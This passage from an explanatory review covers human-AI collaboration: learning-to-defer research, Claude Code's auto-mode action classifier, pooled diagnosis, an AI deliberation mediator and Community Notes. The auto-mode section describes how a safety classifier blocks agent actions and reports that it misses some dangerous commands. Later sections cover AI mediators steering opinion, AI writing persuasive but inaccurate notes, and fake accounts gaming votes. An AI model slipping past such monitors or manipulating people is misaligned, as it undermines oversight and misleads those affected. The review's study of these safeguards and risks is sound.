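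When working alone without AI, researchers tended to suggest technical solutions and commercial staff tended to suggest market-oriented ones. This difference largely disappeared when they used AI, so the AI seems to have supplied some of the knowledge that a colleague from the other department would otherwise have brought.

The Procter & Gamble experiment had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can show augmentation but not synergy. The missing comparison matters because many participants kept more than 75% of the AI's sentences in their final proposals. Proposals written with AI were also longer, at roughly 900 words instead of 380, and evaluators may have mistaken some of the extra length for quality.

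People did contribute by choosing among ideas better than chance. Each individual or pair produced five ideas and picked one to develop, so a random choice would have found the best idea 20% of the time. Pairs without AI found it about 50% of the time, and participants with AI about 37%. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI may have praised ideas too readily, or that people may have understood ideas less deeply when an AI had helped to write them. Participants with AI still produced better proposals because their initial ideas were better.

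In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent built on GPT-4o. Participants had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could see the shared screen, send messages, edit text, and choose or generate images. It could do everything a human partner could except submit the finished advertisement.

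People with an AI partner made 50% more advertisements per worker than people in human pairs, but a human pair made more in total. The totals work out at about 5.8 advertisements for each person with an AI and 3.8 for each person in a human pair, or about 7.7 for the pair. The AI replaced part of what a second person would have done, which is also how Ju and Aral interpret the result. They had no group of people working alone, so they couldn't measure how much the AI added to what one person could do, or test for augmentation or synergy in the sense used here.

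Human raters scored the text of the human-AI teams' advertisements about 0.3 points higher than the other teams' on a seven-point scale, and their images about 0.1 points lower. The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social media platform X, where users saw them 4.9 million times. The two kinds of team did not differ significantly in the rate of clicks, the cost per click or how long people read the report. Advertisements with better text tended to get more clicks, but the human-AI teams' advantage in text quality corresponded to only one or two extra clicks per 100,000 views.

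The best way to work with an AI partner may also differ from the best way to work with a person. Human pairs who sent more friendly and supportive messages produced more, while those who sent more messages about the task produced less. With an AI partner, people who concentrated on the task made better advertisements, and those who sent more social messages made worse ones. Ju and Aral didn't assign people to either style of communication, so more skilled participants may have been more likely to treat the AI as an assistant to instruct.

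## How should decisions be divided between people and machines?

A case should normally go to whichever of the person or the machine is likely to do less harm through mistakes, after accounting for the person's time. This is difficult because someone has to estimate how likely each is to be wrong before anyone knows the right answer. Many systems avoid the estimate by giving the person the same role in every case.

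### Five designs

People use "human in the loop" for at least five ways of dividing the work:

| Design | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The AI advises and a person decides | A doctor reads every scan with a model's advice | Time for every case, and a person who can tell when the advice is wrong |
| The AI decides and passes on hard cases | Software removes obvious abuse from a website and sends doubtful posts to moderators | A good estimate of who is likelier to be right on each case, and people free to take the cases |
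| Each does separate subtasks | A model measures a tumour and a doctor chooses the treatment | A task that splits cleanly, and knowledge of who does each part better |
| A person approves actions | A programmer allows or refuses each command an AI agent proposes | Actions that can wait, and requests that are clear and few enough to read properly |
| People label data or correct outputs | Radiologists mark tumours the model missed, and engineers retrain it | Accurate labels, a varied sample of cases, and regular retraining |

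Human labels and corrections improve only how a machine handles later cases, so a hospital that wants today's scans read correctly needs another design as well. When a machine only advises, a person still decides every case, which takes a lot of human time. Giving people and machines separate subtasks takes less human time and has been associated with better results in experiments, but someone has to check that the parts fit together. Requiring a person's approval can stop an agent's bad action, but if the person refuses, the task is left unfinished and someone still has to decide what the agent does next.

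Deferral has the most developed theory. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) cited Facebook's content moderation as an existing example, in which software filtered out posts that were easily recognised as inappropriate and human moderators screened the rest.

### When should a machine pass a case on?

Since the 1950s, researchers have studied classifiers that can decline to answer. The usual approach, rejection learning, assigns a fixed penalty to each refusal. If the penalty is 0.2 for a refusal and 1 for a mistake, the model should answer only when its confidence is at least 80%.

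Rejection learning doesn't account for what happens after the model declines to decide a case. Usually a person has to decide it instead, and Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) pointed out in *Predict Responsibly* that the person may be less accurate than the model. They imagined a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, working with a doctor who is even worse at detecting them. Rejection learning would send these cases to the doctor, although the model would make fewer mistakes.

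Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed cost with the person's own expected loss, and called the result learning to defer. With a cost for asking, which Mozannar and Sontag's version allows, the rule is to defer when:

person's expected loss + cost of asking < model's expected loss

If every mistake counts as 1, the expected loss is the chance of being wrong. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) also lets designers weight the person's errors to count for more or less than the machine's.

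Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital has 1,000 scans, 800 easy and 200 hard. A model reads 95% of the easy scans and 60% of the hard ones correctly. A doctor reads 85% of each kind correctly.

| Arrangement | Scans the doctor decides | Correct readings |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 1,000 | 850 |
| Doctor takes 200 scans at random | 200 | about 874 |
| Model alone | 0 | 880 |
| Doctor takes 100 of the hard scans | 100 | 905 |
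| Doctor takes all 200 hard scans | 200 | 930 |

With correct routing, the model gets 760 of the easy scans right and the doctor gets 170 of the hard ones. The total of 930 is more than either would get right alone, because the doctor reads hard scans better than the model does, even though she is less accurate overall. If she has time for only 100 scans, the model keeps the other 100 hard ones and gets 60 of them right, for a total of 760 + 85 + 60 = 905. Random routing takes as much of her time as correct routing but gives worse results than the model alone, because the model would read most of the scans she receives better than she does.

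On a hard scan, the doctor's expected loss is 0.15 and the model's is 0.40, so the hospital should defer to her if her reading costs less than 0.25, or a quarter of the cost of a mistake. On an easy scan, her expected loss is still 0.15 but the model's is 0.05, so the hospital should leave the scan to the model even if her time is free.

Madras and colleagues found a similar result in a simulation that used criminal records to predict whether defendants would reoffend. A second program stood in for the human decision-maker. It had information the model lacked, but the researchers reversed its predictions about younger defendants 30% of the time, which made it less accurate than the model overall. Using both still gave the best results. The model learned to defer more often on older defendants, for whom the simulated person was reliable, and less often on younger ones.

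### Why train the model and the rule together?

The simplest way to build such a system is to train the model to be as accurate as possible, train another program to predict when the person will be right, and give each case to whichever is more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag showed that when the model has too little capacity or data to learn everything, this method can waste some of its ability on cases that the person will handle anyway.

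Suppose engineers retrain the hospital's model to concentrate on easy scans, so that it reads 97% of those correctly but only 40% of the hard ones. If the doctor takes the hard scans, the two together get 776 + 170 = 946 right, up from 930 before the retraining. When she is away and the model reads every scan, it gets 776 + 80 = 856 right, down from 880.

Mozannar and Sontag's method treats "defer" as one more possible answer, so a model that sorts pictures into ten classes has eleven outputs. The model divides a total of 1 among them, and its loss on each training case is:

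−log(share for the correct class) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log(share for "defer")

With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss makes each class's share proportional to its probability of being correct, and the share for "defer" proportional to the person's probability of being correct. If the model's best answer on a hard scan has a 60% chance of being right and the doctor has an 85% chance, the best answer's share is 0.60/1.85 = 0.32 and the share for "defer" is 0.85/1.85 = 0.46. The scan goes to the doctor because "defer" has the larger share, as the rule requires when asking the doctor carries no penalty.

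The benefit of joint training varied across tests. With 2,000 training pictures and a simulated expert, the joint method got 70% right and the separate method got 62%. With the full training set, the joint method's average advantage was about one percentage point. In another simulation with very simple models, joint training won by about six points, but only after the researchers changed the loss so that the model ignored the cases the expert got right.

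Mozannar and Sontag also simulated an average human annotator from real people's answers. The jointly trained system got 96.3% of pictures right and the separately trained one 95.1%, but the joint system sent 48% of the pictures to the annotator, compared with 21% for the other. The annotator alone would have got about 95.2% right, so only joint training improved accuracy, though separate training saved more human work. Comparing the two methods at equal human workloads would show more clearly which is better.

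Routing can also make a system less fair than either of its parts. In Mozannar and Sontag's test on detecting abusive tweets, a simulated moderator's rate of wrongly flagging tweets was 3 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. The gap was about 23 points for the model and about 45 for the two combined using the separate method. The joint method did not significantly reduce the combined gap. A company that tested the moderator and the model only on their own would miss this larger gap.

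### When is a model's confidence useful?

A deferral system usually has to rely on the model's stated confidence. The model is well calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when its confidence is 90%, it is right 90% of the time.

If a model is poorly calibrated, the rule gives some cases to the wrong reader. Suppose the hospital's model assigns 90% confidence to the hard scans but reads only 60% of them correctly. Since 90% is higher than the doctor's 85% accuracy, the model keeps them all. The hospital then gets 880 scans right instead of 930, because the doctor never sees the hard ones. An underconfident model sends the doctor too many scans. If it assigns 80% confidence to 100 easy scans that it would read with 95% accuracy, the doctor reads them instead and gets ten fewer right.

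When human time is limited, the order of the confidence scores matters more than their exact values. If the model assigns 99% confidence to easy scans and 90% to hard ones, it is overconfident, but a hospital that sends the doctor the 100 scans with the lowest scores will still choose hard ones. If the lowest scores instead go to 100 easy scans, the doctor reviews those and the total falls to 870, which is worse than if she had reviewed none.

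Good calibration isn't enough either. A model that assigned 88% confidence to every scan would be perfectly calibrated over the thousand scans, because it gets 880 right, but the hospital couldn't use its confidence to tell hard scans from easy ones.

One way to estimate a language model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and count how many answers agree. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defer or Not to Defer* that agreement doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. Their system therefore learns during use how accurate the model is at each level of agreement.

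The system can check a model's answer only by sending the question to an expert. If a few lucky results make the model look reliable, the system may stop sending questions, and the mistake would never be detected. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy. Under their formula, in a run of 1,000 questions, a model that was right on 9 of 10 reviewed answers would count as only about 27% accurate. After 90 correct answers out of 100, the estimate would rise to about 73%. The system therefore sends many questions to experts at first and fewer as evidence builds up.

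### When the person is busy or tired

The rule so far assumes that the person is always available and equally accurate all day. Several methods from 2026 drop one or both of these assumptions.

Saketos and colleagues count the delay that each deferred case causes for the cases behind it. They assume that experts are always right, which makes deferral look more useful than it would be in a real hospital. If a mistake carries a penalty of 1 and asking an expert carries a total penalty of 0.25, the system should defer when the model's accuracy is below 75%, so it would send the hard scans to the doctor. If a long queue raises the penalty for asking to 0.45, the threshold falls to 55% and the model keeps those scans. In their test on medical questions, accounting for the queue made a large difference when experts could not clear each case before the next one arrived, and no difference when they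 could.

People also become less accurate as they work. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. The paper's system learns how a person's accuracy usually changes over a session and accounts for whether their recent answers were right.

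The researchers tested this version of their system on picture sorting, using simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. It was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than ordinary learning to defer. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, though one of the three gains was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the benefit came from knowing when the person usually gets worse, since removing all feedback on recent answers lowered accuracy by less than 0.4 points. Feedback mattered more when the person's accuracy dropped unexpectedly.

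Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, instead count how many cases the person has already handled. Each case deferred to the person adds to their fatigue and affects later decisions, so a system may do better to save them for harder cases. Designers can also set a minimum and maximum share of cases for the person. The tests simulate fatigue as a short warm-up followed by a decline in performance, with no recovery until the next session.

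*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers systems in which both the available experts and their reliability change over time. Experts may also have labelled only some of the training cases, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method that handles the missing labels while controlling how much work each expert gets.

### A workload of hard cases

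Deferral also changes which cases a person sees. If scans are routed correctly, the doctor in the example reads only the hard ones. The example assumed that she reads 85% of these correctly, but she probably finds them harder too. If 85% is her average across all scans, from reading 90% of easy scans and 65% of hard ones correctly, then the model gets 760 easy scans right and she gets 130 hard ones right. The total of 890 is only ten more than the model gets right alone. The hospital therefore has to measure her accuracy on the kind of scan it plans to send her.

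It should also expect her recorded accuracy to fall from 85% to 65% after the system arrives, even if she reads scans as well as before. Hard scans may take longer and tire her more, so a workload limit based on ordinary scans could be too high. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue may depend on case difficulty, but their simulations don't include this effect.

The hospital could mix a random sample of easy scans into the doctor's work. If she decided 40 of the 800, the hospital should expect two more errors, since she gets 90% of easy scans right and the model gets 95%. But it would have a regular check on scans that no person would otherwise see, and might notice if the model became less accurate on them.

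### Approvals and escalation in AI agents

An AI agent can take hundreds of actions in a single task, so asking a person to approve each one is impractical. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking.

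In August 2026 the company changed the default for most individual and team subscribers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the new arrangement works like this:

1. A classifier checks each action the agent proposes and lets it go ahead if it seems safe.
2. The classifier blocks actions that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment.
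3. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user.
4. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the product returns to asking the user for approval.

The classifier is meant never to approve some actions, such as sending secret data to an outside address. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called Auto-review.

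This is a form of deferral, but the return to manual approval depends on the number of blocked actions, not on an estimate of whether the user would decide better. Anthropic justifies the change partly with a test in which the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, though the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that it still missed 11%.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, before the change, among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. If agents make more mistakes on complex tasks, this is the opposite of how learning to defer would divide the work. Anthropic suggests that approving every step is less practical in a long task, and that experienced users, who may bring more of the complex work,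 give agents more freedom.

Data from Claude Code partly support the second explanation. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and interrupting it.

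The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of these stops), while 11% were requests for approval. Stopping to ask is closer to deferral, but it works only if the agent can recognise when it is uncertain. Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. The figures come from one company's customers, and Anthropic used Claude to classify the tasks and the reasons for stopping.

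The kind of decision people are asked to approve may matter as much as how often they are asked. Claude Code users approved 97% of requests to run particular actions but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. The high approval rate for actions doesn't necessarily mean users were careless, because most of the actions were probably safe. But users often know more than the agent about the purpose of the work, and reviewing a plan lets them use that knowledge before the agent does the wrong task.

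## What happens when many people and many AI systems work on one question?

When several people and AI systems work on the same question, the group can gain from more judges, from members who make different errors, or from better discussion. Which of these matters most depends on how the members are connected.

### Pooling separate answers

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) pooled diagnoses that doctors and language models had made independently. They took 2,133 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on written descriptions of patients. About 3,700 doctors had given 40,762 responses to these cases, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same cases to five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

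People and models often use different words for the same disease, so software first matched every answer to an entry in a standard list of medical terms. Each diagnosis then earned points from everyone who named it: 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, multiplied by a weight for that member's accuracy. Here is an invented case in which all the weights are 1:

| Diagnosis | Doctor | Model A | Model B | Total |
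|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clot in the lung | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.00 |
| Pneumonia | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1.83 |
| Heart failure | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.33 |

The blood clot ranks first, although only the doctor put it at the top. If Model A had a weight of 1.5, pneumonia would win by 2.33 to 2.25. The researchers set the weights using a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. Members received more weight for correct answers, especially on cases the others got wrong. All doctors shared one weight because many had answered only a few cases.

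Groups of doctors and models made more accurate diagnoses than groups of only doctors or only models. Adding one doctor improved every model's accuracy, even though four of the five models were better than the average doctor. Adding the weakest model, which was worse than the average doctor, still tended to help slightly. Replacing a doctor with either of the two best models also improved a group, so group size can't fully explain the gains.

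The better explanation is that doctors and models made different errors. Depending on the model, the right diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases. Individual doctors named it in 30% to 38% of the cases the model missed, most often in first place. Doctors named the right diagnosis in 51% of all cases, so they would have caught about 51% of the models' misses if the two had made their errors independently. Their errors still overlapped more than chance would produce, apparently because some cases were hard for everyone.

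The models agreed with one another more than they agreed with doctors, especially when they were wrong. When a doctor and a model were both wrong, they rarely put the same wrong diagnosis first. That difference matters more in diagnosis than in a yes-or-no vote, where any two members who are wrong must agree. In the earlier example, three judges who were each right 40% of the time did worse together than alone because they had only two answers to choose from. If they chose among thousands of answers and never made the same mistake, two correct votes would always win, and one correct vote would tie with two different wrong ones. With ties broken at random, the group would be right 49.6% of the time.

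Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they found as an upper limit on what a clinic could expect, because the platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over very common or very rare ones. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes for doctors to correct.

Asking a whole panel about every patient would be expensive. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a cheaper method in which one person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without AI advice. In the earlier hospital example, the doctor and the model disagreed on 26 scans in a hundred. A second doctor who was also right 80% of the time, independently of the others, would judge about 21 of these correctly. That would bring the total to 92.8 correct scans in a hundred, compared with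 90 for the model alone and 86 for a doctor who sees its advice.

The researchers simulated this method with more than 41,000 real judgments from ten datasets. It was more accurate than AI advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall, and needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Part of the gain must come from the extra judge, because the advice method used only one person.

The rest came from how people handled disagreement. When the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, people who received its advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time, whereas the second judge independently gave the right answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person's first answer was right, people kept their answer 80% of the time, but the second judge avoided the AI's mistake only 47% of the time. The method still did better overall because the AI was right in 77%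 of cases. It needs people who are reasonably good at the task, and it did worse than AI advice with explanations in three tests on fake hotel reviews, where people did barely better than chance.

### Passing work from one member to the next

Members who see one another's work can build on it, as the problem solvers in Hong and Page's simulation did. Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) tested this with a word-guessing game in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*. A player tries to find a hidden word, such as "compass", and after each guess gets a score for how close the guess is in meaning. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and each new round began with the best earlier guess and its score.

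The researchers compared four arrangements:

- a different person played each round;
- one person played all ten rounds alone;
- the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash played every round;
- a person or Gemini, chosen at random, played each round.

An exact match would score about 202. The researchers took the best score reached by each round and averaged these across rounds and games, which rewards groups that get close early. The mixed groups averaged 87.8, followed by the groups of people, people working alone, and finally the AI-only groups at 65.3. The groups of people had caught up by the ninth and tenth rounds, so the mixed groups improved faster but didn't finish ahead of them.

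Gemini tended to get stuck when it played with copies of itself. In about 99% of its rounds it searched close to the word it had received, even when that word had a poor score. People searched further away when the score was low than when it was high. A person's guess could therefore lead Gemini to a better area, which it then searched efficiently. Gemini did much better in mixed groups than in AI-only ones, while people's scores hardly differed between mixed and all-human groups.

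To test whether groups of people and Gemini did better simply because they contained two kinds of player, Li and colleagues also ran groups that mixed Gemini with another company's model, GPT-5.1. These groups averaged 72.8, better than either model alone (65.3 and 64.1) but well below the 87.8 for groups of people and Gemini. Adding GPT-5.1 to Gemini therefore improved the score by about a third as much as adding people did.

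This control doesn't show that people bring something no AI could. People were also better at the game than Gemini, so adding them raised the group's ability as well as its variety. Greater ability can't explain the mixed groups' whole advantage, since they also beat the all-human groups on average. But the researchers tried only one pair of models, and another pair might differ more in how they search.

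Better discussion seems to have contributed little. In further AI-only games, Gemini's scores didn't rise significantly when it could see the full history of guesses or when it could write several sentences of advice for the next player. Making its choices more random didn't help either. The groups seem to have gained from members who searched differently, and an immediate, reliable score probably helped. People writing a policy or designing a product rarely have such a score, so they may not know which contribution to build on.

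### An AI mediator

Political questions often have no correct answer to score, and a group may want a statement its members can accept. Citizens' assemblies bring people together to discuss such questions, but they are expensive and hard to enlarge. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built an AI mediator and tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They called it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

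The participants usually worked in groups of five and spent about 15 minutes on each question:

1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combined the predicted rankings as if counting votes in an election, and gave the group the leading drafts.
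5. The participants rated and ranked these drafts, and the winner went back to the group.
6. Each person privately wrote a criticism of the winner. The system used these to draft revised statements, and the group ranked those too.
7. The participants chose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

The counting method in steps 4 to 6 keeps similar drafts from splitting the vote. Suppose six of ten people prefer a compromise and four prefer a stricter policy. If the compromise has two almost identical versions, and each is the first choice of three people, the stricter policy wins a simple count of first choices with four votes. But it loses six to four when compared directly with either version of the compromise. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election contributed more to people's approval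 of the statements than any other part of the system.

In one experiment, each of 75 groups had a sixth person who acted as a mediator. Participants preferred the AI's statement to that person's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the AI's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for the statements' greater length. The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the system is better than an experienced mediator.

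Criticism improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version 64% to 68% of the time, and a separate experiment showed that revisions did better when the system had seen the criticisms. Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so a group split four to one scored 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person joining the larger side raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person switching in one of every five discussions.

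People who only read and rated one another's opinions did not move closer together. But opinions converged in much the same way when a human mediator's statement beat the AI's. The improvement therefore seems to come from the form of discussion, in which someone collects private opinions and drafts a common statement. The AI mainly makes this faster. There were no extra judges, and agreement is not evidence that the group was right.

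Tessler and colleagues also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Agreement rose there too, though the assembly had no expert witnesses or fact-finding stage. The researchers think newer models could handle hundreds of opinions at once, but they tested groups of no more than five. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that such a mediator doesn't reduce the work for participants, who still have to read, write and come back.

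### Notes that opponents find helpful

Community Notes, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch on Twitter (now X), involves many more people. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful.

Raters don't state their politics. The system infers viewpoints from past ratings, using a model that X has published:

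predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A lenient rater calls most notes helpful. The last term is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The system finds the values that best fit all the ratings and publishes notes whose helpfulness score is high enough. Support that shared viewpoints can explain goes into the last term, so it doesn't raise the note's helpfulness score.

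Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 raters lean one way and 10 the other. All 90 call Note A helpful and all 10 call it unhelpful, while 80% of each side call Note B helpful. Note A wins a plain vote by 90% to 80%. A simplified version of the model keeps only the two terms for the note and fixes viewpoints at +1 and −1. A note's helpfulness is then the average of the two sides' approval rates, so Note B scores 0.8 and Note A scores 0.5.

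The benefit comes from raters who are likely to make different errors. Agreement between opponents is better evidence than agreement between allies, because one side's bias can't easily explain it. The system can't correct a mistake that both sides share, and it may hide an accurate note that one side dislikes.

Its record reflects this caution. Researchers writing in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2024 judged more than 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. But most proposed notes never appear, and those that do often come late. In a 2025 study of about 40,000 posts, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues estimated that a note cut later reposts by nearly half, but reduced total reposts over a post's life by only a little over 11%, because much of the sharing happened before the note appeared.

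AI could speed up the writing of notes. In July 2025 X started a pilot that let outside developers submit AI-written notes, which people still rated. In early 2026 it began testing notes that start as an AI draft and change in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. This increases the supply of notes but not the number of people rating them, and *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), written partly by people who work on the system, warned that AI could produce more notes than volunteers can rate. It also warned that AI could learn to write notes that are persuasive but inaccurate.

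### Who frames the question, and who steers the answer?

The wording of a question can decide much of the result before anyone answers. The explainer *Habermas Machine* notes that participants in those experiments answered binary questions, which a language model proposed and the researchers vetted. Someone asked whether to privatise the National Health Service could write that it should stay public but work differently, yet the measure of group agreement recorded only whether people agreed or disagreed with a position. Community Notes gives volunteers more control, because they can choose which posts need a note.

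Looking for agreement is also open to objection. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, because he did not say that discussion should be organised to produce consensus. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* examines the values built into the machine, including the role it gives to participants. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. These criticisms have some force because participants in the experiments never spoke to one another, and people who have to live with a group decision may need to understand their opponents as well as approve a written statement.

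Even a fair mediator needs a rule for combining preferences. Suppose four people rate Statement X at 7 out of 7 and a fifth rates it at 1, while all five rate Statement Y at 5. X has the higher average, 5.8 to 5, and would win a vote by four to one. A rule that protects the least satisfied person would choose Y. An earlier version of the Habermas Machine used both kinds of rule. Tessler and colleagues point out that rules based on strength of feeling may reward people who exaggerate, whereas a ranking records only the order of preferences.

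In the 2024 experiments, Tessler and colleagues checked whether the mediator was steering people. On a scale from "agree" to "disagree", 96% of the group statements fell within the range of the members' own opinions. Minority views had 29% of the weight in the first statements, almost exactly their share of the group, and 36% in the revised ones. Groups in the citizens' assembly often moved in the same direction. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. But the researchers found no significant link between the side the statements favoured and the direction in which groups moved.

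This result is reassuring but incomplete. The test measured position on one scale, so it could miss a mediator that influenced people by choosing which reasons to emphasise. It also covered only one system, whose developers weren't trying to manipulate anyone.

Instructions to AI agents can change how much a group converges. Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, placed 25 participants in a grid where each could see neighbours' statements about whether red meat causes disease. In AI-only grids, the measure of division after eight rounds was 0.36 when the agents were told to reflect what the group would probably agree on, and 0.57 when they were told to give their own opinion.

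The grid that mixed people and AI ended with the least division, 0.20, compared with 0.45 for people alone. But the researchers ran each of these grids only once, and repeated AI-only runs had a standard deviation of roughly 0.3, so chance could easily explain the difference. Arguments against the claim also disappeared from the mixed grid, and a less divided group isn't necessarily better informed.

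### Fake participants

All these methods assume that each contribution comes from a separate member who is trying to help. An attacker can easily break this assumption with automated accounts. Suppose 1,000 people vote independently and each is right 55% of the time. The crowd will almost certainly choose the right answer, with about 550 votes for it and 450 against. With that split, an attacker with 101 accounts can make the wrong answer win by 551 to 550. Because the fake votes are perfectly correlated, they don't tend to cancel out in a large crowd as independent errors do.

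Some false contributions are easy to detect. The Human Diagnosis Project lets users who submit random characters or profanity keep using the platform, but excludes their answers from its analyses. A plausible wrong diagnosis would be harder to spot. Weighting members by past accuracy helps when the right answers eventually become known, though an attacker could answer honestly for a while to earn a high weight.

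Community Notes is harder to overwhelm with numbers, but an attacker can use accounts that pose as members of the smaller side. In the earlier example, ten more accounts on the larger side that approved Note A would leave its score at 0.5. If those accounts had first built up a history of rating notes as the smaller side does, that side's approval of Note A would instead rise from 0 out of 10 to 10 out of 20, and the note's score would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. The same accounts could also keep an accurate note from appearing by rating it unhelpful. X's real model has further safeguards, but people have a reason to pose as opponents in any system that gives extra influence to agreement between opposing sides.

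In the Habermas Machine, three fake participants in a group of five would be a majority. The counting method protects against duplicate statements but does not stop one person from posing as several. Tessler and colleagues accept that fair results depend on participants who represent the population and take part in good faith. For the citizens' assembly, they recruited people through an organisation that selects them by lottery, which makes it much harder for one person to join under many names.

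Choosing participants by lottery still doesn't prove that they wrote their own opinions. Someone might paste in a chatbot's answer to save time, and if many people used the same chatbot, the mediator would receive similar arguments from people who had never thought about them. With the approach in *Habermolt*, people would openly delegate deliberation to AI representatives, and organisers would need to check that each representative belongs to a real person and reflects that person's views.

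## How do networks and connected devices change what people and machines do together?

The shape of a network affects who sees whose work and how soon, so the same people and machines may solve a problem in one network and get stuck in another. Connected devices add sensors and machines that act in the physical world. Warnings, advice or mistakes can then reach millions of people within seconds.

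### When do more links help?

A hub is a node (a member of a network) with far more links than most. Six people in a line have five links between them, and news takes five steps to travel from one end to the other. If all six are connected to one another, they have fifteen links, and news takes one step to reach anyone.

In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) asked people to search for a high-scoring number and showed them their neighbours' guesses and scores. Networks with long-range links did better on problems that needed little exploration, because a good guess spread quickly. On problems that needed a wide search, networks made of local cliques did better. People also tended to settle on similar answers even when a different answer was equally good.

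An invented example shows why a densely connected group can settle on a design too early. Six people are designing a machine, and each copies any design they see that scores higher than their own. They are connected in a line, so each sees only their neighbours' designs. The person at one end has a design that scores 60 and can never get beyond 70. The person at the other end has one that scores 40, but she can add 10 points each round until it reaches 100. The first design takes five rounds to reach her, and by then hers scores 90, so she keeps it. If everyone could see everyone's designs, she would see the better score after one round, when hers had reached only 50, and give hers up. The group would then finish at 70. On an easy problem, where every improvement leads towards the same best design, early copying does no harm and saves time.

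Later experiments gave conflicting results on hard problems, and in some of them dense networks did better on those too. One explanation is that people copy in different ways. Barkoczi and Galesic, in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, found that dense networks do better when people copy the most common answer among their contacts. When people copy the most successful contact, as in the invented case, sparse networks do better.

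*Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) offers another explanation, that neighbours can do more than copy. In its simulation, 16 problem solvers searched a landscape with many peaks, and each had a skill that revealed some solutions the others couldn't see. Copying meant moving to a neighbour's solution, while collaborating meant staying put and learning what the neighbours' skills revealed from there. A doctor copies when she adopts a cardiologist's diagnosis, and collaborates when she asks what the cardiologist notices in her own patient.

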